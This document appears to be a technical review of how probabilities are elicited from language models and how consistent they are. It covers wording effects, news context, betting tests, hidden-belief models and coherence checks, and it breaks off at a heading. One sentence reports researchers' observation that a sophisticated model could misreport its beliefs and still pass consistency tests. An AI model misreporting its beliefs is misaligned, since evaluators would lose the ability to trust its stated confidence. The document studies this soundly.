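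Some errors were large. In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, a total of 123%. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

Gemini gave a 3% probability that a conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths, but 10% when asked if the death toll would "reach four figures". With the same change in wording, Gemma 4's answer dropped from 20% to 10%.

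The rate of broken rules overstates how often the wording mattered. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation, however small, and sampled the answers at temperature 0.7. If a model answers 30% half the time and 35% the other half, two identically worded questions will get different answers half the time. Also, in one pair of questions, courts "block" a rule in one and "strike down" the rule in the other. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the two probabilities don't have to be equal.

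Coherent answers within one conversation don't necessarily mean the model has a stable estimate. If it has just given 35% for a blockade, it can answer the opposite question by subtracting 35 from 100. Filbry and colleagues suggest that seeing the earlier answers is enough to make the later ones coherent.

Suppose Gemini gives the same first answers about a blockade of Taiwan as it did in separate conversations, then calculates the second by subtracting the first from 100%. The probability of a blockade would be 35% if the evaluator asked about a blockade first and 12% if they asked about its absence first. Each conversation would be coherent, but the forecast would depend on the order of the questions. An evaluator can check for this by reversing the order in a new conversation.

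Asking each version of a question in a separate conversation is better for measuring how much the wording affects the estimate, because the model can't copy or adjust an earlier answer. Asking all the versions in one conversation is still useful if the goal is a set of consistent probabilities.

### News and other documents

Documents can contain evidence, unlike harmless changes in layout, so an up-to-date news article should often change a forecast. But the article can also mislead the model.

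Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put 150 yes/no questions to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without news. Each news prompt contained up to ten excerpts from before the day the question appeared on a forecasting site. The table averages the four models' accuracy.

| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
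| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All subjects | 64% | 62% |

Gains in some subjects and losses in others nearly cancelled out. With only 25 questions per subject, the differences between subjects are uncertain. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall in any subject and rose from 63% to 66% overall.

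Karkar and Chopra describe several ways in which news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day. A model first answered no, but switched to yes when given headlines about record highs. Another question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model switched from no to yes when given news describing such an increase as "likely", although no government had put it into effect.

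News excerpts can lead the model to misread a question. One question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Many of the excerpts were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model answered as if the question were about the trucking show and got it wrong.

These examples illustrate possible errors but don't show how common they are. The difference in the tariff case is like the one between "you learned" and "someone said", because a report that something may happen is weaker evidence than a report that it has.

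The study's calibration scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures because the prompt asked for a "confidence" without defining it. The study scored this number as the probability of "yes". In the share-index example, "no" came with 0.34, which makes sense as a probability of "yes", but in the tariff example "no" came with 0.85, which seems to be confidence in "no". Scoring the tariff answer as an 85% chance of "yes" would reverse its meaning.

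### Telling evidence from irrelevant text

To find out whether a change is justified, an evaluator can compare prompts with and without relevant evidence. Each version needs several runs, all in new conversations. These invented results are for one forecasting question:

| Text added to the prompt | Average probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| None, but with harmless changes to the layout | 0.41 |
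| An unrelated article | 0.52 |
| An article that makes the event more likely | 0.60 |
| An article that makes the event less likely | 0.30 |

Repeating the original prompt shows how much the answers vary by chance. If they vary by about two points, the layout has no clear effect, and both relevant articles move the probability in the right direction. But the unrelated article raises it by 12 points, so much of the 20-point rise after the favourable article may come from adding an article at all rather than from its content. It is fairer to compare the favourable article with the unrelated one, which gives a difference of eight points.

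Across many questions, the evaluator should average the absolute changes. Otherwise, a layout that raises some probabilities and lowers others could appear to have no effect. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that can make suitable edits automatically, such as doubling some spaces, breaking lines at a fixed width or replacing numbered lists with bullet points.

This comparison tests the direction of an update but not its size. Bayes' rule gives the correct size if the evaluator knows how strongly the evidence favours one outcome:

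odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if yes) / P(evidence if no)

A probability of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3. If an article is three times as likely to appear when the event is going to happen as when it is not, the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. A model that moves to 0.90 has overreacted, because that would require a ratio of 13.5 instead of 3.

For real news, nobody knows the exact ratio, but an evaluator can ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then check whether the model's update matches those probabilities. Filbry and colleagues did this with a game in which the model identified an animal from yes/no answers. Without reasoning, the models' updates soon diverged from what their own probabilities implied. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten answers. An update that passes this check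 can still be wrong if the model misjudges the strength of the evidence.

Filbry and colleagues also tested updates with known correct results by inventing proteins and giving the model all the necessary probabilities. In one example, the correct probability for one protein after a measurement was 96.7%. Gemma 4 gave 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% with reasoning. The model could therefore calculate the update when the prompt specified how strong the evidence was, which news articles rarely do.

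News articles also often repeat one another. Ten reports of the same rumour provide little more evidence than one, so updating the odds separately for each report would greatly exaggerate the update. An evaluator can test for this by adding a second copy of an article to the prompt. The copy contains no new information, so any change in the model's probability beyond random variation is an error.

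## Whether the number predicts what the model does

A model's different answers to the same question might be imperfect measurements of one degree of belief, or they might be mostly unrelated. Researchers can test this by checking whether the model's answer in one format predicts its answers in others, including decisions such as whether to accept a bet.

### Three views of what lies behind the answers

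One view is that every format is a noisy measurement of a single belief. The probabilities from different formats would then differ but rise and fall together, like the readings of imprecise thermometers in the same room. The best argument for this view is that people's answers also change with the form of a question, yet knowing what they believe still helps predict what they will do.

On a rival view, the format creates the answer. A model doesn't have to look up a stored probability before computing its next token. The strongest evidence for this view is that different formats can give very different probabilities. In Li and colleagues' negation pairs, Qwen's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to less than 1 when taken from the answer tokens, and to slightly more than 1 when the model stated them. If one belief underlies both results, it is hard to say which format measures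 it.

The remaining view is that a model has something like a belief but doesn't hold it as a probability. It may only lean more or less strongly toward an answer, and each format converts that leaning into a number or a choice in its own way. This would explain why answers in different formats can rise and fall together even when their levels differ. Huang's acceptability ratings were somewhat similar, since they tracked the models' moral choices but weren't probabilities.

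Part of the dispute is about what "belief" means. Keeling and Street distinguish a mental state that helps cause behaviour from a number that merely summarises an agent's choices. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean the mental state, although consistent choices could show only that such a number exists.

They give reasons to doubt that the usual readouts track a belief. The rescaled answer-token probability leaves out words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "yes" with 12% on "probably". Two wordings of the same question can give different token probabilities, so relying on one of them is arbitrary. Answer frequencies depend on the temperature and on any rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Sampling at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens avoids that distortion,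 but it doesn't explain why the frequencies should match a belief.

### Sixteen prompts about the same case

These objections are strongest against any single prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead used 16 prompts about each case and asked whether one hidden number could account for all the answers. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

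- **Kidney screening:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and blood pressure history.
- **Werewolf:** whether a particular player is a werewolf in a game where players have secret roles, given the transcript so far.
- **Survey experiments:** whether the average outcome will be higher in one condition of a social science experiment than in the other.

One prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked the model to pick one of five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of these also specified when the model should act.

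Those 12 prompts presented the same decision in three ways. One version gave a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 33.3%". Another said that missing a case was *r* times as costly as screening a healthy patient. The last offered a bet that gained *r* points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when its expected gain is at least zero:

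*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × 1 ≥ 0, so *p* ≥ 1/(*r* + 1)

The threshold is therefore *t* = 1/(*r* + 1). A bet that pays 2 to 1 is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%, so a model that gives an event a 60% probability and turns the bet down has made a choice inconsistent with that probability. The same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

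### The hidden number

Their statistical model gives each case one hidden value, *z*, between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt *j*, the chance that the language model acts (by screening the patient or accepting the bet, for example) depends only on *z*:

log-odds(act) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log-odds(*z*)

This has the same form as the first section's equation relating a stated probability to a forced choice. The slope *β*ⱼ must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes action more likely. The stated probability is treated as a noisy report whose average is *z*, which puts the hidden value on a probability scale.

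Each prompt has its own *α* and *β*, so two prompts can share a hidden value and still lead to different decisions. In this invented example, *β* is 3 for both prompts, while *α* is 2.08 for the prompt with a threshold and 0 for the bet:

| Hidden value *z* | Chance of screening (threshold prompt) | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

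The chance of acting rises with *z* in both columns, but it reaches one half at *z* = 0.333 for the threshold prompt and at *z* = 0.50 for the bet. When *z* is 0.40, a model like this contradicts itself by usually acting on the threshold prompt but not on the bet, even though one belief accounts for both choices.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest. Their score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made almost no difference.

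The most capable models also remained predictable in new situations. Equations fitted to two of the three ways of presenting a decision still predicted answers to the third, and equations fitted to two of the three domains predicted answers in the third. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate in these tests.

For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, measured as the score above chance. For example, if the other answers together score 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, a stated probability with 90% of their predictive power is 0.36 above chance and scores 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other answers.

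More capable models also acted on more accurate thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to those in the prompts and differed little between prompts that gave a threshold, costs or a bet. Weaker models' thresholds were further off and depended on which of these the prompt gave. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion rather than an error. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities.

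### How much the hidden number proves

These results are strong evidence against the view that each format produces an unrelated answer, at least for capable models. They don't show that a model stores one number and uses it each time, because two separate calculations can agree when they use the same evidence. For example, if one program estimates a patient's risk of kidney disease and another decides whom to screen, both may respond to age. One hidden number would then predict both programs' outputs, even though the programs calculate them separately.

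In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times without giving a number, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the models' reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. So if these models have beliefs, the beliefs form partly during a reply and can differ between two runs of the same prompt.

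The main experiment also didn't test answer-token probabilities or immediate forced choices, because it asked for reasoning before the answer and used the answer the model wrote. None of its instructed thresholds was above 33.3%, so it provides no direct evidence about decisions that require a high probability. It dropped every case in which any of the 16 replies was unreadable, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but very few for the strongest models.

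### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's probability for an event, then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs.

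A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%, but against it if the market's is 80%. No model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any test, and the GPT models often bet on the other side more than half the time. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, which rewards cautious betting, most models' bets were further from the best amount than a bet of zero would have been.

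In a warm-up, the market gave heads a probability of 25% or 75% on a fair coin, and every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the underpriced side. But neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so the warm-up can't show whether a model bets on the more likely outcome regardless of price. If such a model gives an event 60% when the market probability is 80%, it will bet on the event and appear to contradict its forecast. Its mistake would be ignoring the market price, and it could still be acting on its forecast.

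Some of the other contradictions may come from how belief was measured. One of the two measures was the probability of the answer token in a forced choice between "T" and "F". A model that always gives the likelier answer can assign "T" a probability of 0.99 even when its estimate for the event is only 70%. If the market price is 80%, the model should bet on the event according to the token probability, but against it according to its actual estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also made bets that contradicted the probabilities they stated.

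A model's choices of side when maximising money and when maximising the logarithm of money had a correlation of about 0.9. Something consistent was therefore guiding the bets, even though the measured probability did not capture it.

Pal and colleagues found weaker links between confidence and behavior in two other tasks. One let the models search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but Mistral Small's stated confidence and Llama 3.1 8B's answer-token confidence were almost unrelated to how often they searched. In the other, a user told the model its answer was wrong. The models were only moderately more likely to give up answers in which they had little confidence.

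Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across all the tasks and measures, the average correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17, and this figure is uncertain because each comparison included at most seven models. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible that the usual measures miss the belief that guides a model's actions, or that the model has no fixed belief to measure.

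Their results conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder less than it first appears. The two studies tested different models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models contradicted themselves. The studies also measured different things. A score based on the order of cases ignores a constant error, but a bet can reveal it. Suppose a model always acts as if its probability were 15 points below the one it states. Its stated numbers would perfectly predict which cases it is more willing to bet on. Yet if it states 60% and the market probability is 50%, it acts on 45% and bets against the event, when its stated probability favors betting on it.

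### What the stated number leaves out

Both studies need a known payoff or threshold to determine what a model should do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that work without one. Two doctors may hold the same beliefs but weigh mistakes differently, so one diagnoses a disease at 30% probability and the other waits for 70%. The tests allow for any such preference, and for some randomness in the choices, as long as the preference does not change from patient to patient.

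One test is whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease and diagnoses 50 of them with it. If 20 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50 are ill, the stated probability is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 are ill. But the decision separates patients at 40% risk from patients at 20% risk, so the stated probability leaves out information that affected the decision.

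The other test is whether the model's choices shift towards actions that are more useful if the patient is ill as the stated probability of disease rises.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged cases of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, and could diagnose either way or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test that checks for missing information. Recalibrating the probabilities did not help, which makes sense because giving every patient in the 30% group the same new number doesn't distinguish between them.

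The stated probability was often missing only a little information. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% to 6% for the other models. The decisions also usually moved in the right direction, with Llama 4 Scout on the fever cases the only clear exception.

A model with a single belief could still fail the first test because of noise or rounding. For example, if its estimates for two patients are 28% and 32% but it writes 30 for both, its decisions can still differ in a way that reflects the patients' actual risk. If formats are noisy measurements of one belief, any single number should fail this test, and combining many answers should help. Smolin and Wilder found little information missing from the hidden value for their most capable models, but they estimated that value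 from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested.

Passing both tests would show only that a model's behaviour can't be told apart from that of an agent who holds the stated belief, not that the model holds it. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. They also found that models with consistent decisions were not always better at the separate task of keeping their probabilities coherent.

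### Decisions with a known correct probability

When a model makes a bad decision about a real patient, it is hard to tell whether the model gave the wrong probability or used a good one badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, told these errors apart by using invented data for which they knew the correct probability. Each prompt showed earlier examples with up to five yes/no features and an outcome, then described a new example. They asked for the probability of a positive outcome and, in a separate prompt, for a decision given the penalty for each kind of mistake.

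They compared the model's decision with the best one and divided the extra expected cost into two parts:

total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra cost of acting on the stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the further cost of the decision the model actually made. For example, let the correct probability be 0.60, a false alarm cost 7 and a miss cost 3. Acting is then worthwhile only above 70%. Deciding "positive" has an expected cost of 0.40 × 7 = 2.8, and "negative" costs 0.60 × 3 = 1.8, so the wrong decision costs an extra 1.0:

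| Stated probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | positive | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | positive | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | negative | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the decision is better than the stated probability would justify. A negative residual like this suggests that the model did not base its decision on that probability.

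With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost no points at any of nine thresholds from 10% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with high reasoning. With more features, these models began to lose points, mainly because their probabilities were wrong. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because the prompt didn't explain how the features affected the outcome. The loss was smaller when Sun and colleagues scored the same answers against another reasonable rule.

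GPT-5.5 without reasoning was much less consistent, and its decisions often didn't follow from its probabilities even on the simplest problems. When Sun and colleagues gave the model the probability and asked only for the decision, it reliably chose correctly with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Some of its errors without reasoning therefore came from weighing the costs badly, not from a second, hidden belief.

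This helps explain the better results in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, where models wrote out their reasoning before every answer. It also makes those results weaker evidence about immediate yes/no answers. With five features, GPT-5.5's decisions were much worse without reasoning than with it at thresholds of 70% and 80%, far above any that Smolin and Wilder used.

Sun and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B to improve either its probabilities or its decisions. If both came from one belief, improving one should help the other. Training on probabilities made them more accurate but improved decisions requested separately much less. Training on decisions improved the decisions but barely changed the stated probabilities, and the researchers suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut to the right action. Even before training, the model made better decisions when it could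 see the probability it had just stated, so part of the problem was that it did not use its own estimate unless it was in the prompt.

This is the best evidence here that a model can answer the two kinds of question in partly separate ways. But it comes from small models (Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results), which Smolin and Wilder found to be the least consistent. Treating the formats as noisy measurements of one belief predicts most of what the strongest current models do after reasoning. For weaker models, and for answers given without reasoning, the evidence better fits the idea that the model has a leaning, which each format converts into an answer differently.

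### Why a predictive number can still be wrong

A number can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be a bad estimate of what will happen. Suppose a model gives 30% whenever the true risk is 10%, and screens everyone whose risk it estimates to be at least 20%. The number predicts its decisions, but the model screens patients whose true risk is half the intended threshold.

Smolin and Wilder's method can't detect this error because it uses the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of the hidden value. If those probabilities are all too high, the hidden value is too high as well.

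Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, gives an extreme example from a version of chess in which each player secretly chooses which piece the opponent must capture to win. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the probable location of the opponent's hidden piece every turn. Its captures fitted its stated beliefs, but of the 62 pieces it captured after giving them a probability above 50%, only one was the hidden piece. The result comes from one small model, and the pieces easiest to capture are probably the least likely to be the hidden one.

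Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Their reported confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

A model's probabilities may also be too high on some questions and too low on others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Lowering every probability by the same amount would improve the probabilities on hard tests but worsen those on easy ones.

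Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that a badly scaled number can still be useful. They tested ten models on very difficult exam questions, where a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost *λ* points, and declining scored zero. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100.

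Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the formula to their stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score. After adjusting for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models had not used. But all ten scores were still below zero, so a system that declined every question would have done better. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence was 89%, and its calibration error was about 50 percentage points.

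## Choosing a format, checking it and correcting it

An evaluator should choose a format based on what the probability will be used for, because no format is best for every purpose. The evaluator should then check whether the model's answers agree with each other, which does not require known outcomes. Finally, the evaluator can correct the errors that these checks or past outcomes reveal.

### Matching the format to the use

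Asking for a number is usually best for a forecast, because a forced choice can hide the difference between 70% and 99%. It also works with models whose interfaces don't return token probabilities. The main weakness is that models round their answers, which matters most for rare events, where 1% and 5% can call for very different decisions.

Some systems act when a probability passes a threshold, for example by sending a suspicious email to a person for review. These systems need a format that ranks cases well. Answer-token probabilities take little compute, since the model writes only one token, and they can separate cases that would all get a rounded 85 if the model wrote out a number. The evaluator should choose the threshold on past cases with known outcomes, using the same format as the finished system. A threshold calculated from how harmful each kind of mistake is works only if the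 probabilities are calibrated.

When exactly one of several answers applies, an option list is useful because its probabilities sum to one. Li and colleagues advise against treating separate yes/no probabilities as a distribution, and against mixing formats in one decision rule. Jev also chose the right label more often from a list than through separate yes/no questions. But each option's probability depends on the rest of the list, so the evaluator should use the same options every time. Separate yes/no questions are better when several answers, or none, may apply.

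An evaluator needs more than one format to assess a model's views on a contested question, because there is no outcome to show which format was right. They can ask about both sides of the question, swap the order and labels of the answers, and compare the results with ratings and free-text replies. A view that appears in only one format may be a product of that format.

### Checking answers against each other

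A consistency check uses questions whose probabilities must obey a known rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten such rules. They include the three that Filbry and colleagues tested, on paraphrases, negation pairs and narrower versions of an event. Another is a rule for conditional probabilities:

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B)

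For example, if a party has a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and cuts taxes must be 30%.

Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately. They used a language model to write the related questions, then had a model reject sets in which the questions weren't logically related as intended. The check matters because a badly written opposite question can make a coherent model look incoherent.

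Random variation can also make a model's probabilities break a rule. To measure this variation, Li and colleagues asked every question twice. For a negation pair, the evaluator adds the two probabilities in each pass, takes the difference between the two sums, and divides it by √2. If the sum is 0.86 the first time and 0.90 the second, the result is 0.04/√2, or about 0.03. The average over many pairs estimates how far from one the sum would be, on average, for a coherent model with the same amount of noise.

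### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

A Dutch book is a set of bets that exploits incoherent probabilities for a guaranteed profit, and the size of that profit can measure the incoherence. Suppose a model gives 0.62 to "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.24 to "Will there be no rain tomorrow?" At these prices, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't cost $0.86 together. Exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer gains $0.14. Larger bets would make larger profits, so the measure needs a limit on the betting.

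*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to one unit. With half a unit on each ticket, the guaranteed profit in the rain example is 0.07. This is also the smallest adjustment that makes the pair coherent, if an adjustment is measured by the largest change to either probability. Adding 0.07 to each answer gives 0.69 and 0.31.

The same method works for larger sets of questions. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges for a stock's return, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. Someone who buys a third of a unit of a bet on each range and sells a third of a unit of a bet on the combined range, at those prices, gains a third of the difference, about 0.011, whatever the stock does. With many events, a standard optimisation program finds the most profitable bets.

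Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices move as someone trades, which limits the profit without limiting the stake. For a negation pair with probabilities *p* and *n*, the guaranteed profit is:

profit = −2 × ln[√(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*)]

The profit in the rain example is 0.023. In the paper, a set of answers counts as failing if the profit is at least 0.01, which is about the profit from a pair of answers of 0.50 and 0.60.

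This version penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of one by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for each, but the formula above gives 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. The formula therefore suits rare events better, since a small change in their probability can be a large change in the odds. Scores from Andrews and Sarkar's measure can be compared only when they cover the same set of events, because adding events can raise the profit but never lower it.

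### How the prompt affects coherence

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 events, all concerning a stock's return the next day, and put each question in a separate conversation. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

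Adding irrelevant notes from the user to the prompt could increase gpt-oss-120b's incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one offering an uninformed guess of 70%, but even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. Even if the optimistic note is weak evidence about the stock, it should move related probabilities together and leave them coherent.

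Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs. Asking about an event and its opposite in one prompt reduced incoherence, and asking about all 14 events together nearly eliminated it. An evaluator who needs a coherent set of forecasts can ask for them together, but separate conversations are a better test of a format.

By contrast, Jev's answers changed no more when Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item in one request than when they repeated a request.

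### What passing a check means

In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' probabilities often broke the rules of probability, in some of the same ways as people's. A year later, Paleka and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 52% of pairs based on news.

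GPT-5 did far better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The researchers repeated a survey about the 2020 US presidential election, giving GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 participants. For each of three states, the questions included how likely Donald Trump was to win it and how likely Joe Biden was. The sum of the two probabilities differed from one by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5.

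This near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The six questions about single states came first, and the prompt always kept the seven most recent questions and answers. GPT-5's first answer about a state was therefore still in the prompt when it gave its second, and it could have subtracted the first from 100. The questions also named the rival candidate instead of using "not", so they did not test the effect of negated wording.

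In the same test, GPT-5 sometimes gave two results both happening a higher probability than one of them alone, which breaks another rule of probability. It did this in 18.8% of its judgments about such combinations, and people did it in 58.5% of theirs. A model that passes the negation check can therefore still be incoherent on other questions.

The strongest current models may need harder checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in all possible cases, weighted by how likely each case is. For example, if a storm has a 30% chance of arriving and the chance of a power cut is 90% with the storm and 20% without it, the overall chance of a power cut is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. The models had to infer the chance of each case from records in the prompt.

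The models passed simple checks in almost every case but still made errors on this law. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest errors, averaging 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. At a probability of 50%, an error of 0.12 is about three percentage points. Longer reasoning did not predict better coherence. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps to separate a persistent error from one caused by a particular phrase.

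Checks also differ in how much they reveal about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues correlated each model's average guaranteed profit with its Brier score. Both are better when lower, so a positive correlation means that more coherent models were more accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
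| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only about a dozen forecasting set-ups contributed to each correlation, and better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. The results still support using several checks, including the conditional one. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its answers carry no information. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

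### Better calibration without better coherence

A model's probabilities can remain incoherent even after an evaluator improves their calibration. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give evidence of this from factual questions in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They measured confidence as the share of 16 runs that gave the same answer.

Telling the small model Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. But the average difference in its confidence between two wordings of the same question fell only from 0.498 to 0.488. In another comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences reduced its calibration error from 0.365 to 0.325, but its errors on a coherence test grew by 15% and its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

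The coherence test used two-step questions, such as naming a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Confidence in the full answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Llama 3 8B's average error on this test from 0.244 to 0.144, so calibration and coherence sometimes improve together. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

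Matta and colleagues also report that a Qwen reasoning model was less confident in 31% of cases when the prompt supplied the answer to the first step, even though this makes the question easier. Some of these drops may be reasonable. For example, if a model is asked about a director's birthplace and knows the birthplace of the wrong director, learning the right name can lower its confidence. The model was therefore probably incoherent in fewer than 31% of cases.

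### Reconciling a negation pair

An evaluator who has asked both questions of a negation pair can combine the answers into one probability. In the rain example, 0.62 is a direct estimate of the chance of rain, while 0.24 for no rain implies 0.76. There are several ways to combine them:

| Method | Calculation | Chance of rain | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.62 + 0.76) / 2 | 0.690 | Both "yes" probabilities are too low by the same number of points |
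| Averaging log-odds | (0.49 + 1.15) / 2 = 0.82 | 0.694 | The same shift in log-odds lowered both |
| Rescaling | 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.24) | 0.721 | Both are too low by the same factor |

In the formula of Paleka and colleagues, the log-odds average is the price that guarantees the largest profit. This average suits a token bias because such a bias shifts the log-odds.

The choice matters more for rare events. If a model gives 2% to an event and 90% to its opposite, averaging gives 6.0%, averaging log-odds gives 4.5% and rescaling gives 2.2%. The evaluator can't tell from these two answers alone which assumption is right, and needs outcomes from similar questions to choose.

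The average of the two estimates always has a better Brier score than the mean of their separate scores. The improvement is the square of half the difference between the estimates, so for 0.62 and 0.76 it is 0.07², or 0.0049. But the average can be less accurate than the better of the two estimates. If the original question gives good forecasts and the model handles the negated one badly, averaging will usually make the forecasts worse than using the original question alone.

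This may partly explain why Paleka and colleagues did not find a reliable gain in accuracy when they made GPT-4o mini's forecasts consistent. Their method improved coherence on the rules it enforced but not reliably on the others.

### Correcting a lean towards yes or no

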